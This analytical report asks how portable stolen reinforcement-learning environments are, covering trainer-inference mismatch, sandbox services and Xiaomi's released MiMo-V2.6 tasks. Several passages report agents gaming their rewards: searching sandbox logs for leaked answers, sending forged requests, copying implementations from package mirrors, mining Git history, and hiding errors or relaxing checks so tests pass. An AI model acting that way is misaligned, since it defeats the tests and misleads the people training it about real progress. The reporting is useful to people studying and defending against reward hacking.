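Miles does the same job in a session server, a program between the harness and the inference engine. The harness sends ordinary text messages, and the server matches them to the tokens it has stored and encodes only what is new. An environment that handles only text can therefore supply exact training data, as long as its model requests go through this server.

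Some harnesses make matching difficult because they alter earlier messages before sending them back. Miles has several settings for how closely two messages must agree. The loosest compares only the sender's role and the visible text and ignores tool calls, so two turns that ran different commands can count as the same message. Miles may then train the model on a history that contains a call the model did not make.

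Harnesses such as Claude Code also replace old turns with a summary when the context fills up. Hugging Face handles this by training only on the tokens generated after the last rewrite, which may leave a few hundred usable tokens out of tens of thousands. Miles can instead store the session as a tree and train on each branch separately.

Exact tokens also save computing time. A typical software repair takes 30 to 50 turns. If each turn's tokens continue the previous turn's exactly, the trainer can process the attempt as one sequence instead of 30 to 50 overlapping ones. LMSYS puts the saving at about a factor of ten.

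Most of the setup work depends on the model. Qwen3, for example, stops generating just before a newline that its template requires, so Miles has to add the newline. A maintainer registers each model family once and tests it, first on formatted conversations and then with the live model. That registration works for every environment that connects through the session server, so a rival would do this work once for its own model rather than for each stolen environment.

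### Replaying the choice of experts

Identical tokens can still get different probabilities in the rollout and the trainer, especially in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks (experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks. RadixArk gives the example of a token that went through experts 2 and 7 during the rollout but through 2 and 8 in the trainer. The update then changes expert 8, which had no part in producing the token, instead of expert 7.

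In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then ran the same tokens through Megatron. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

Rollout Routing Replay reduces this mismatch by recording the experts used during the rollout and making the trainer use the same ones. KL divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ. Replay cut it from 1.5 × 10^-3 to 7.5 × 10^-4 between the rollout program and the trainer. A comparable model without experts had a divergence of 6.4 × 10^-4, so replay removed most of the extra disagreement. It made training 3.45% slower.

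Ma and colleagues trained the same model twice on R2E-Gym-Lite, a public set of software tasks, once with replay and once without. The run without replay collapsed after about 90 steps and scored 31.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while the run with replay stayed stable and scored 38.6%. Both runs used the same tasks, so the difference came from the training stack.

On mathematics, the run without replay collapsed at step 60 with a best average score of 62.2, while the run with replay lasted all 180 steps and reached 71.8. These are each run's best scores, so they don't count the damage after the collapse. By the time of the collapse, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens.

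Replay is not always necessary. When Ma and colleagues started from the base model instead of a fine-tuned one, capping the ratios was enough to prevent a collapse, and the average score was 69.2, compared with 70.7 with replay. RadixArk also relied on capped ratios without replay in its GLM-5.2 run, and the divergence between the two programs ended close to where it began. Replay also requires memory to store the routing record, which is about 60 MB for a 32,000-token rollout in a model with 60 mixture-of-experts layers and eight active experts per layer.

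Miles can also remove the numerical disagreement by making both programs run matching arithmetic. The recorded probabilities then agree exactly, but rollouts take longer, and the September report lists only two small Qwen3 models as supported, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

### Replaying the candidate set

Another mismatch comes from how inference engines choose tokens. Many use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p and discards the rest. Suppose p is 0.97 and the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08. These add up to 0.98, so the engine keeps all three tokens and divides their probabilities by 0.98, which raises the first token's probability from 0.60 to about 0.612.

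A trainer that considers the whole vocabulary still computes 0.60, so the ratio is 0.60/0.612 = 0.98. The other two candidates have the same ratio. Unlike rounding errors, this error always goes in one direction, so it doesn't cancel out. At 2% per token, it would shrink the ratio for a 1,000-token sequence to about 1.7 × 10^-9. The real effect is smaller, because the model is almost certain of many tokens, and for those the engine discards very little.

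The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the fix in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The inference engine records which candidates it kept for each token, and the trainer computes its probabilities over the same candidates. DeepSeek reports, without giving figures, that combining this with top-p sampling kept the model from mixing languages during training. DeepSeek also replays expert routing, which it calls crucial for stability.

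At least one other large production system now uses both kinds of replay. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used them to train the models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). At a typical threshold of 0.97, the engine kept fewer than five candidates per token on average, so the records were small and added negligible overhead.

### Limits on stale rollouts

The sampling model and the trained model also diverge because the trainer keeps updating the weights while rollouts are running. Miles measures this gap as staleness, which is the trainer's current weight version minus the oldest version used in a group of attempts. Suppose seven attempts began under version 12 and a slow one began under version 9. If the trainer has reached version 13 when it collects the group, the staleness is 4. Miles drops groups whose staleness exceeds the user's limit and can queue their tasks for another try.

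In the GLM-5.2 run, the weights used for rollouts were 1.7 steps behind the trainer on average, according to LMSYS. The median training step took 263 seconds. At that pace, a 15-minute coding attempt, the average length Du and colleagues measured, would span more than three weight updates.

Staleness limits are one place where an environment's own properties affect the trainer. Average rollout time varied by a factor of 66 across 25 of Xiaomi's data sources, and the company sets a separate limit for each source. A rival that applied one strict limit to a stolen suite would discard many of the slowest attempts, which may well come from the most demanding tasks. Once it noticed the problem, it could fix it by changing a setting.

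Trainers can also drop individual attempts that have drifted too far. DeepSeek averages the logarithm of π_rollout/π_train over an attempt's tokens and ignores the attempt if the average exceeds a threshold and the attempt scored below its group's mean. *CARM* (2026) tested the below-mean condition on the model Qwen3.5-9B, using its own measure of mismatch. With the same tasks, removing the condition so that the trainer dropped mismatched attempts whatever their reward raised the score on problems from the AIME mathematics competition from 60.28% to 75.63%.

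### What a thief would still have to supply

Almost all of this machinery is separate from the environment. The token buffer, routing records, candidate sets and weight versions come from the inference engine and the trainer, and don't depend on a task's files, sandbox or verifier. A lab that already trains agents has had to solve these problems for its own environments, so a stolen suite adds little work here, and the need for this machinery gives the suite's owner little protection.

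A rival without a working training stack would gain much less from the theft. Ma and colleagues' training run on software tasks collapsed even though the tasks were good, because the two halves of the stack gave inconsistent results. Stolen logs of old rollouts would not solve this either, because they contain tokens and probabilities from the owner's model, and the rival needs fresh ones from its own model.

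However, the missing software is now public, including Miles and the launch script for the GLM-5.2 run. That run used 64 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, so hardware and experienced engineers are probably bigger obstacles than code. Other well-funded labs are therefore the most able to use a stolen suite, and the need for a system like Miles hinders them least.

The main exception is an environment that controls generation itself. Frameworks at Miles's two outer layers record their own tokens, so a private environment built this way may call the owner's inference engine directly and depend on its record format. A rival could replace that engine's interface, or remove the recording code and connect the rest at the innermost layer. The second option is probably easier if the code is well separated, but it doesn't yet work in Miles for computer-use environments because the session server can't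 record screenshots.

Environments that call an internal inference service for their rewards are harder to move. In *MiMo-V2.6*, a model-based grader compares the attempts within a group to separate better solutions from worse ones that also pass the tests. Grading took 12.7% of the computing cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model. A rival with the grader's code and prompts would still need a capable judge model and a similar amount of computing. In Miles, the rival would also have to compute these rewards outside the innermost layer, since they depend on the whole group. The corrections in this section compare probabilities and take the rewards as given, so they would not reveal a replacement judge that ranked attempts differently from the owner's.

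## Sandboxes at training scale: two published systems

Every attempt at a stolen task needs a working sandbox, and a training run needs many at once. Du and colleagues' batch of 64 tasks, with eight attempts at each, would need 512 sandboxes if all the attempts ran together. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that supplies sandboxes for coding agents at Amazon. Its usual sandbox reserves two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, and 21 of these fill the memory of a 96-processor machine, so 512 would take up 25 machines.

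Most of the reserved capacity is idle, because a sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model to write the next command. A sample of 198 Amazon sandboxes used on average 10.5% of their reserved processor time and 1.9% of their reserved memory. DeepSeek therefore puts far more sandboxes on each machine than their reservations would allow. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 3,200 containers can run stably on one machine. A single job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and a unit of about 160 machines has run around 380,000 at once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that training the company's V4.1 models pushed demand into the millions.

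This hardware is still cheap next to the GPUs. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs in three of Amazon's training campaigns, so a rival that can afford to train on a stolen suite can also afford to run the suite's sandboxes. The software that manages the sandboxes and the outside services that tasks call are bigger obstacles.

### Separate copies and warm pools

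*MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang et al., 2026) presents an open-source training framework from Salesforce. The framework connects to every environment through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call tools, and manages the sandboxes those tools use.

Each rollout gets its own copy of the environment because the reward usually depends on the environment's final state. If eight attempts at a bug fix shared one repository, one correct fix would make the tests pass for all eight, until another attempt broke a file and made them fail for all eight. The test results wouldn't show which attempt deserved the reward. The framework also keeps each sandbox until scoring ends, since hidden tests often run in the same container that the model edited.

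Whether the framework can reuse a sandbox depends on the tasks. Its web-research tasks all need the same two tools, one for searching and one for reading pages, so it starts a pool of identical sandboxes in advance, resets each one after use and gives it to the next attempt. Its coding tasks each have their own repository and container image, so a sandbox prepared for one task can't be used for another, and the framework creates each sandbox on demand.

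Creating sandboxes on demand is slower, but it seems to add little to training time. At Amazon, it took a median of 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. Waiting for a sandbox at the start of an attempt took at most 0.9% of the time in the training steps that Yan and colleagues traced. A warm pool for scoring cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but it more than doubled the reserved processor time, and three pairs of runs showed no clear gain in training speed after the first step. A rival could therefore do without the owner's pooling software, at least at first.

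Reusing a sandbox can also corrupt rewards, because resetting a repository does not remove a package or background process that the last attempt left behind. Yan and colleagues tested this with both real patches and planted leftovers. An ordinary reset led to 64 wrong outcomes in 787 gradings, while a reset that also compared the sandbox with a record of its original state led to none. So a task that gives correct rewards in the owner's stack can give wrong ones in a stack with a weaker reset.

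### Replacing the isolation technology

MCP-Universe RL manages sandboxes through a provisioner with four operations: `create`, `reset`, `health_check` and `destroy`. The rest of the framework calls these operations and contains no code for any particular container system. Salesforce supplies one provisioner for Docker and another for Apptainer, which runs containers without a permanent background service. The web-research tasks use Docker, while the coding and general tool-use tasks use Apptainer. Luo and colleagues found that no single container system worked well for both shared pools and one image per task.

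A short specification names each task's tools, instruction and verifier. If the task has files or other state, the specification also includes a container recipe and functions that prepare the sandbox and clean it up. Only this specification has to change for a new kind of task.

Luo and colleagues tested the design by training gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three public datasets from other research groups. The model's success rate rose from about 11% to 43% on software repairs, from 22% to 52% on web research, and from 48% to 55% on everyday applications such as shopping and banking. This is some evidence on the third test of portability, because training on tasks built elsewhere improved a model in a new stack. However, the rates come from the training tasks, so they do not measure how much the model improved on new problems. A thief might also lack the documentation that comes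 with public datasets.

A task can behave differently under a different isolation system, even if both systems offer the same four operations. The service in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) initially used only gVisor, which puts a substitute for the Linux kernel between the sandbox and the machine. As its engineers added more complex tasks, including some with several linked containers, a growing number of them ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs. DeepSeek offers four kinds of sandbox, from reusable containers for short scripts to complete virtual machines, and the caller has to choose one that suits the task. A stolen task built for a virtual machine might start normally in a rival's container and fail several steps later.

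Defences against cheating also depend on the sandbox service. Huang and colleagues caught agents searching the logs of DeepSeek's management software for leaked answers and sending the software forged requests. DeepSeek then blocked access to those logs and communication channels. A rival's service would have different logs and channels, so it would need its own blocking rules.

### One lifecycle for phones, desktops and browsers

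Environments differ much more when the agent operates graphical applications. Alibaba's MAI-UI Team (2026), in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, describes training a model on phones, desktop computers, web browsers and search tools. All four follow the same lifecycle:

1. `acquire` leases an environment to one attempt, so that screenshots and actions go to the right device and screen.
2. `reset` puts the environment into the task's starting state.
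3. `step` carries out the model's actions and returns what it sees next.
4. `evaluate` runs the verifier.
5. `tear_down` cleans up after the task.
6. `release` ends the lease so that another attempt can use the environment.

The system uses two kinds of platform-specific adapters. Backend adapters start each kind of environment, capture its screen and carry out actions. Task adapters contain the platform's rules for resetting and verifying. For example, each attempt in a browser gets a fresh session with its own cookies and storage, while a simulated phone needs the right data in its applications. If the model and the platform use different actions, the system translates them and rescales the coordinates of each click. A competent team could write the six-operation interface quickly, but replacing missing adapters would take much longer.

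The simulated environments would probably be portable. The MAI-UI Team runs Android in an ordinary container instead of a conventional emulator and hosts the applications' servers itself, so it can copy a complete simulated phone with its applications onto ordinary machines. Across all four platforms, the team has run up to 10,000 simulated environments at once on Alibaba Cloud.

The team also trains on more than 100 physical phones with over 150 applications, because models that do well in simulation often fail on real devices, where pop-ups, permission requests and changing content interrupt them. A scheduler tracks the health of each phone, application, account and network connection, and avoids unhealthy phones until a person has inspected them. A judge model reads the record of each attempt to separate the trained model's mistakes from phone or network failures. A thief could copy the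 scheduler and the judge's prompt, but would still need phones, accounts and people to maintain them.

### What the openenv-scaling benchmark measured

One published benchmark suggests that running environments at scale takes very little hardware. Hugging Face's *Scaling OpenEnv* (2026) measured how many simultaneous sessions an environment server could handle with at least 95% of them succeeding. An eight-core machine handled 2,048, or 256 per core. Two cluster machines with 96 cores between them handled 16,384, or about 171 per core. The two-machine version handled only 128 sessions until engineers corrected the settings of its load balancer, the program that distributes requests among the servers.

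That 128-fold improvement shows how much a rival could lose to a configuration mistake and how easily it could recover. The session counts are a poor guide to coding environments, because an action in Hugging Face's *Benchmark Environment* only tells the server to wait for a given number of seconds. The environment has no repository to load or test suite to run, and many sessions share one container. Amazon reserves two processors per sandbox, so each processor supports half a sandbox, about 500 times fewer than the benchmark's 256 sessions per core. The benchmark is a good test of whether a server can pass messages for thousands of light environments, such as word games.

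Heavy sandboxes fail in other places. Yan and colleagues estimate that in three of Amazon's training campaigns, between 91.2% and 99.7% of attempts had no sandbox failure, before counting retries. In the worst of the three, almost all the failures to obtain a sandbox happened because a service that has to approve new containers was unreachable. In a fourth campaign, only 69.5% of recorded starts obtained a sandbox, although the figure was 99.7% in the 27 of 39 runs that avoided such incidents. Amazon's engineers got these results on their own cluster, so a rival should expect sandbox trouble whether it stole its tasks or wrote them.

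### What copies as files and what does not

A suite's outside dependencies affect its portability more than the number of sandboxes does. Some dependencies are files that work anywhere, while others are services that somebody has to keep running.

| Dependency | Does it copy as files? | What a rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| Container images | Yes, but they can be very large | Storage, or the recipes to rebuild them |
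| Mock applications and local databases | Yes | Nothing beyond the sandbox |
| Image registry | No | Its own registry, with the images in it |
| Package mirror | No | A mirror with the same package versions |
| Licensed applications | Only the program | Its own licences |
| Live search services | No | Its own account |
| Live user accounts and phones | No | New accounts, devices and maintenance staff |

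Environments built on mock software are the easiest to move, because a thief who copies one gets both the application and the state that determines the reward. One of the datasets in MCP-Universe RL simulates shops, banks and travel sites with local code and databases, and its verifier queries the database after each attempt. Xiaomi's released environments, covered in the next section, also use mocks.

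Images are also files, but their size gives some protection. In one week, DeepSeek's sandboxes drew on 82.8 TB of container data and 50.9 TB of virtual-machine data. Copying all 133.7 TB at 1 gigabit per second would take more than 12 days, which gives the owner time to notice. However, a thief with the recipes might not need the images. In one comparison, *SWE-MiniSandbox* used 13.5 GB of storage, compared with 605 GB for the usual images, and prepared each environment in about a quarter of the time.

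A recipe works only while everything it refers to is available. Amazon once could not create some sandboxes because a base image had expired from its registry. Its engineers had to rebuild the image, pin the exact version in the recipe and extend the registry's retention period. A thief would have the same problem with every recipe that refers to the owner's private registry, and could not ask the owner for the missing image.

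Package mirrors, which are local copies of public software libraries, affect scoring as well as setup. DeepSeek runs them on several servers at once because an outage can make agents fail tasks, which corrupts their rewards. Its training framework controls which mirrors each task may access. Agents have used mirrors to find existing implementations of the code they were supposed to write, so a rival that allowed more access than the owner did would make some tasks easier to cheat on.

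Too little access causes the opposite problem. Yan and colleagues ran the reference solutions to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under varying network, processor and memory conditions. The verdict changed on 15 tasks, 11 of which depended on network access. In SWE-Gym, the verdict changed on 115 of 2,401 tasks, or 4.8%. An exact copy of the files can therefore fail the second test of portability, because a sandbox with different limits can score the same attempts differently.

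A rival can find many of these tasks with little compute by running the reference solutions before training, as *CodeMidas* does. Amazon's version of this check takes 0.06–0.14 sandbox-hours per task. A suite of 10,000 tasks would take 600–1,400 sandbox-hours, or less than three hours with 512 sandboxes running in parallel. The results would point to tasks that need a different network rule or more memory.

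Live services are harder to check. The web-research tasks in MCP-Universe RL use commercial search and page-reading services, and any customer can open an account. But the results can change after the owner writes a task, and a page that contained the answer may disappear. This lowers the value of old tasks for the owner as well as the thief.

### Renting the missing layer

A rival can rent sandboxes from companies such as E2B, Modal and Daytona instead of building a service like DeepSeek's or Amazon's. *Miles v0.1* makes renting easier by separating the choice of sandbox provider from the layer that connects an environment framework to the trainer. There is a strong case that renting is enough for ordinary coding tasks with complete images. Building a sandbox service is also getting easier. DeepSeek has released part of its image-storage code, and Yan and colleagues plan to release the main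 parts of Sandman.

Amazon's engineers first rented sandboxes through a managed service from the company's cloud division, but its limits caused problems. At the time, the service offered only one size of sandbox and did not accept custom images. It allowed 1,000 simultaneous sessions by default, while a later campaign needed up to 1,728 attempts running at once. When many short mathematics and programming attempts ended together, requests to close their sessions reached about 117 per second against a limit of 30, and some attempts timed out. Yan and colleagues did not test other hosted services, so these limits may be a poor guide to what a rival could rent today.

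Scale is a more general difficulty. Beam's developers had to combine sandbox capacity from several locations and providers to meet the demand of their training runs. DeepSeek rents cloud machines when its own cluster is more than 80% full, but it first copies 30 TB of image data to the cloud. Those images cover 70% of its container tasks, and the rest have to stay on its own machines. A thief who rented cloud machines would also have to copy the images first, and that would put stolen data on another company's systems, where someone might recognise it.

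Renting helps least with tasks that depend on live accounts or physical phones. A rented container can run a copied mock of a shopping application, but it does not provide the owner's accounts on the real one. A rival would probably do better to keep those tasks' instructions and write new tasks around applications and devices it already has.

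## Xiaomi's released environments on a different base model

When a lab publishes its own environments, outsiders get much of what a leak would give them. In September 2026, Xiaomi published about 7,000 training tasks with their verifiers, a training framework and a set of simple harnesses, according to its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6*. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reported the release of the accompanying models on 22 September.

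Xiaomi then trained a model on these tasks, starting from Alibaba's small open model Qwen3.5-9B instead of one of its own. A thief would also be training a model the tasks were not written for. But Xiaomi's engineers knew the tasks and used a framework they had built, so the experiment is weak evidence about moving environments to a foreign training stack. It is much better evidence about whether the environments improve a new model, which is the third test of portability.

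### A sample of the full suite

The released tasks come in four families.

| Domain | Task family | Tasks | Verifier | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Software engineering | About 3,000 | Executable tests | The task's container |
| Cybersecurity | Reproducing known bugs | About 1,000 | Rule checks | The container and the compiled program |
| General | Knowledge work | About 1,000 | Rubric-based judging | Local files and databases, and a judge model |
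| Visual | Web development | About 2,000 | Visual grading | A browser, and probably a judge model that can read images |

There are also about 1,000 music-generation tasks.

The release is a small part of what Xiaomi uses. Each step of its main training run used 1,568 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, so the four families together would last fewer than five steps without repeats. The 30 steps Xiaomi charts would use about 47,000 tasks at that rate, counting repeats. Xiaomi's *CodeMidas* pipeline alone produced 5,545 coding tasks, more than all the coding tasks in the release. Training an older Xiaomi model on these tasks improved it on all five benchmarks tested, and using more good tasks helped more. A thief with the whole suite would therefore probably gain more than someone using only the release.

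Xiaomi also chose what to publish, and a thief would take tasks it may have held back. Its internal coding tasks include some from licensed data vendors and some based on requests from its employees, and it may not have been free or willing to release either kind.

### Four verifiers, from most to least self-contained

The coding tasks are among the easiest to move, because the tests run in the same container as the code. They also benefit from checks that Xiaomi describes for its internal coding tasks. Where a reference solution exists, the tests must give the expected results before and after it is applied, in eight reruns. A coding agent also attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent independently judges whether each attempt is correct. If the auditor disagrees with the reward, the task needs review, because its tests may be too strict or too lax. These checks take the owner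 a lot of work, but they produce a corrected test file that a thief could use without repeating them.

In the cybersecurity tasks, the model gets a C or C++ project with a known bug and must find an input that triggers it. Such projects can crash in dozens of ways, so the verifier has to check that the input caused the right crash. It uses a sanitizer, a debugging tool that reports the type of fault and its location in the code, and accepts the input only if both match the original bug report.

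Comparing two short pieces of text takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time. Xiaomi considered asking a language model instead, but the model's verdict on the same input changed from run to run. Xiaomi also rejected the common method of checking that the input crashes the old version of the program and not the repaired one, because that method rejects correct answers when the repair is incomplete. The matching rule should work in any stack that runs the same compiled program. A rival that recompiled the program with different settings would have to check whether the crash is reported in a different place.

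For knowledge work, the sandbox is easier to move than the reward. Xiaomi uses mock office software that keeps all its data in the sandbox, so copying the files copies the whole workplace. The reward comes from a rubric of yes-or-no items. Code checks some of them, such as whether a database holds the right value or a file has the right format. A judge model checks the rest, which might include whether a memo explains why two accounts don't match.

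Xiaomi looks for ambiguous items by having the same judge score them several times and by comparing different judge models. Xiaomi did this to make the rewards reliable, but it should also make them more portable, since a new judge is less likely to reach a different verdict on an item when several judges already agree on it.

Visual grading depends most on the judge. When the task is to copy an existing design, Xiaomi mostly uses fixed rules to compare the two images, for example pixel by pixel. But the released family is web development, and Xiaomi's examples include open-ended requests, such as a website about Ethiopia's heritage in a warm palette. In internal training, Xiaomi first scores such pages against a rubric covering working code, layout and basic appearance. It then compares all the pages made for the same request and rewards the clearly better ones. Two judges will usually agree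 on whether a page loads, but they may well disagree on which of two working pages looks better.

A rival could therefore score about 4,000 of the 7,000 tasks, or 57%, without a language-model judge. The other 3,000 probably need one for at least part of the reward.

### Replacing the judge

In its main run, Xiaomi used a version of MiMo-V2.6 from before reinforcement learning as the judge for knowledge-work tasks. It hosted this judge itself to keep the scoring stable. Around the time of release, the *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face contained only the two finished MiMo models and the small one based on Qwen, so an outsider working from that collection would have had to use a different judge.

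Training can tolerate some differences between judges. Say the original judge gives four attempts scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the advantages are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. Here is what happens with four possible replacements:

- A more generous judge adds 0.1 to every score. The mean also rises by 0.1, so the advantages stay the same.
- A harsher judge halves every score. The advantages are half as large, but standard GRPO divides them by the standard deviation, which has also halved, so the update is the same as before.
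- A judge with different taste swaps the scores of the best and worst attempts. The trainer now pushes the model towards the worst one.
- A very lenient judge gives every attempt full marks. All the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing.

More generally, if the new judge's score is a·s + b, where s is the old score and a is positive, then b always cancels and a cancels in standard GRPO. The rival needs a judge that ranks and spaces the attempts roughly as the old one did, even if its scores are higher or lower overall. This is easier than reproducing the original scores. A capable model with the owner's rubric can probably do it for most knowledge work, though I expect more trouble with web design.

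### Grading that goes beyond the tests

Xiaomi's main run also used judges on coding tasks, where tests had already determined whether each solution passed. To reward the better passing solutions, Xiaomi used two methods, each on a separate share of these tasks.

For some tasks that the model usually solved, an agent compared several earlier attempts and wrote a rubric in advance. During training, a grader used it to score the quality of the solution and of the work that led to it. The reward was the product

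R = R_test × S_solution × S_behaviour

where R_test is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A passing attempt with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.72, while one with 0.6 and 0.5 earns 0.30. A failing attempt still earns 0. Even if all the attempts in a group pass, the model can learn from the differences between them. This would help a rival whose model is stronger than the owner's and finds many of the stolen tasks too easy. The rubrics are also text, so they can be copied along with the tasks.

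For the remaining coding tasks, a grader compared the attempts while training was under way. It moved some of the credit from weaker passing attempts to better ones. In the earlier example of eight attempts with three passes, each pass has an advantage of +0.625, for a total of 1.875. Suppose the grader gives the best pass a quality factor of 1 and the other two 0.5 each. Multiplying by these factors leaves 0.625 + 0.3125 + 0.3125 = 1.25. The trainer then scales all three up by 1.875/1.25 = 1.5 to restore the original total:

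- the best pass gets 1.5 × 0.625 ≈ +0.94
- each of the other two gets 1.5 × 0.3125 ≈ +0.47
- each failed attempt keeps its −0.375

In practice, Xiaomi limits the scaling factor and then re-centres the advantages so that they sum to zero.

This grader is a separately trained model, so a thief who took only the task files would not have it. Xiaomi tested the grader's effect by training the smaller MiMo model on coding tasks with and without it. Without the grader, attempts grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the model had trouble improving further. It also learned behaviors such as hiding errors and relaxing checks to pass the tests. With the grader, the pass rate was still improving at step 52.

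The larger model's run cost $2.6 million, and 12.7% of that, about $330,000, went to grading. Any rival that can pay for the rest of the run can afford this too. Xiaomi presents its experiments on the released tasks as ordinary GRPO baselines, so the gains on those tasks probably did not depend on the extra grading.

A judge that runs as a service can also interrupt training. Xiaomi had to restart the larger model's run after step 14 because the judge had become unreachable over the network. The system could ignore an individual unusable grade and keep the original advantages, but this did not prevent the restart. The smaller model's run was also interrupted, between steps 15 and 16, when a failure in the cluster software crashed the containers for the cybersecurity tasks. Both interruptions happened on Xiaomi's own infrastructure, with its engineers available. A rival could expect them too,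 though they would delay training rather than make the tasks unusable.

### Clean-up and an outside count of leaks

To stop its models from cheating, Xiaomi removed leftover files that could reveal a solution, deleted the repository history after each task's starting point and restricted network access before training. It then had an agent look for remaining ways to cheat and fixed what the agent found, repeating this until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. Each round exposed new weaknesses, including many that Xiaomi had not seen during training. Audits continued during the final run, and confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts.

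CMLKevin and Sun (2026) gave a much worse outside count in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, writing that two thirds of Xiaomi's released environments had leaks in their Git logs, the records of a repository's changes. Their post doesn't explain how they got this figure, but it may come from an article they link to on MiMo and reward hacking by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. CMLKevin and Sun plan to offer audits for reward hacking to Chinese labs, so they have an interest in the problem being serious.

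The figure probably refers to the coding tasks alone. Coding and cybersecurity together make up only 57% of the tasks in the four families, and the knowledge-work and web tasks have little need for a project's history. Two thirds of the coding tasks would be about 2,000.

That number is hard to reconcile with the clean-up Xiaomi describes. The released copies may not have gone through all of it, or the agent may have missed this kind of leak. The outside count may include traces that would not help a model solve the task. Some of the protection may also have been in Xiaomi's sandbox service, as it was in Du and colleagues' system.

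Whatever the cause, a new owner can't assume that a suite from a serious lab is free of leaks. If the count is right, a model trained on these tasks without further protection could learn to look up the fix in the repository's history. Its training reward would rise, and the owner might mistake this for progress. Once someone knows about the problem, it is easy to fix with a script that trims every repository's history. Finding unpublicised leaks takes the kind of repeated search that Xiaomi ran.

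### What distillation did and what the environments did

Xiaomi trained its Qwen-based model in two stages. In the first, distillation, the small model learned to imitate material generated by MiMo. The data contained 77.4 billion tokens across the four domains, of which the model was trained to reproduce 27.2 billion. In the second stage, Xiaomi ran reinforcement learning separately for each domain, starting from the distilled model each time. Comparing the scores after each stage separates the effect of distillation from that of reinforcement learning.

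| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | After distillation | After RL | Gain from distillation | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 32.1 | 8.3 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench (mini) | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 | 25.6 | 15.7 |
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 25.3 | 2.8 |
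| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 25.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| OfficeQA Pro | 9.0 | 19.5 | 24.8 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| JobBench | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| MiMo General Bench (mini) | 28.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 | 33.7 | 8.4 |
| MiMo Visual Coding (mini) | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 | 2.3 | 8.4 |

On average, distillation added 16.2 points and reinforcement learning added 7.5. On MiMo Code Bench (mini), the score rose from 19.5 to 59.9, and distillation accounts for 32.1 of those 40.4 points, so crediting the environments with the whole rise would overstate their effect almost fivefold.

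The pattern is reversed on SWE-bench Verified, where reinforcement learning produced 5.1 of the 6.2 points gained. SWE-bench has been public since 2023, and Qwen's developers had probably already trained their model on similar repairs, which would leave little for distillation on MiMo's examples to add. Reinforcement learning also contributed more than distillation on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and MiMo Visual Coding (mini).

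The four benchmarks with "mini" in their names are Xiaomi's own, and their tasks follow the same distributions as the training tasks. Reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 10.2 points on these four and 5.9 points on the seven public benchmarks. The public figure is the better measure of how much training in the environments helped the model with other work. On the in-house coding benchmark, the test tasks might also share the leaks that CMLKevin and Sun describe, in which case part of the gain could come from cheating. On the benchmarks scored by a judge, a model can gain points by learning what a particular kind of judge rewards.

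Some of the smaller gains may be noise. The 2.8-point rises on AutomationBench and Toolathlon-Verified, which both test work across several applications, come from a single attempt per task. But all 11 scores went up, which would be very unlikely if reinforcement learning had no effect.

The Terminal-Bench result is the most encouraging one for a thief. Xiaomi groups this benchmark of command-line tasks with its general-domain results, so the score presumably belongs to the model trained on about 1,000 knowledge-work tasks. If so, training on this fairly small set raised performance on a different kind of work by 15.7 points. The score on an internal music benchmark also rose, from 45.7 to 52.5, and a separate coding experiment with several harnesses found gains.

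All these scores come from Xiaomi, which made the tasks, supplied the framework and had a reason to make its release look good. A run by another lab, in another trainer, would be a stronger test of portability. The outside count of leaks checks the quality of the tasks but does not show whether they improve a model elsewhere.

### A thief without the demonstrations

Someone who stole only the environments would not have the 77.4 billion tokens of MiMo's output. Xiaomi did not report reinforcement learning on plain Qwen3.5-9B, so we don't know what results the thief would get. But the benchmark scores allow a rough estimate of how much the model could learn.

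Because the in-house benchmarks resemble the training tasks, the model's score on them is roughly its chance of success on a training task. Plain Qwen3.5-9B scored 5.7% on the cybersecurity set. By Bay and Yearick's formula, about 63% of groups of eight attempts would be wasted at that rate, nearly all because every attempt failed. After distillation the model scored 31.3%, and about 5% of groups would be wasted. For coding, the plain model scored 19.5%, so about 18% of groups would be wasted, compared with less than 1% after distillation.

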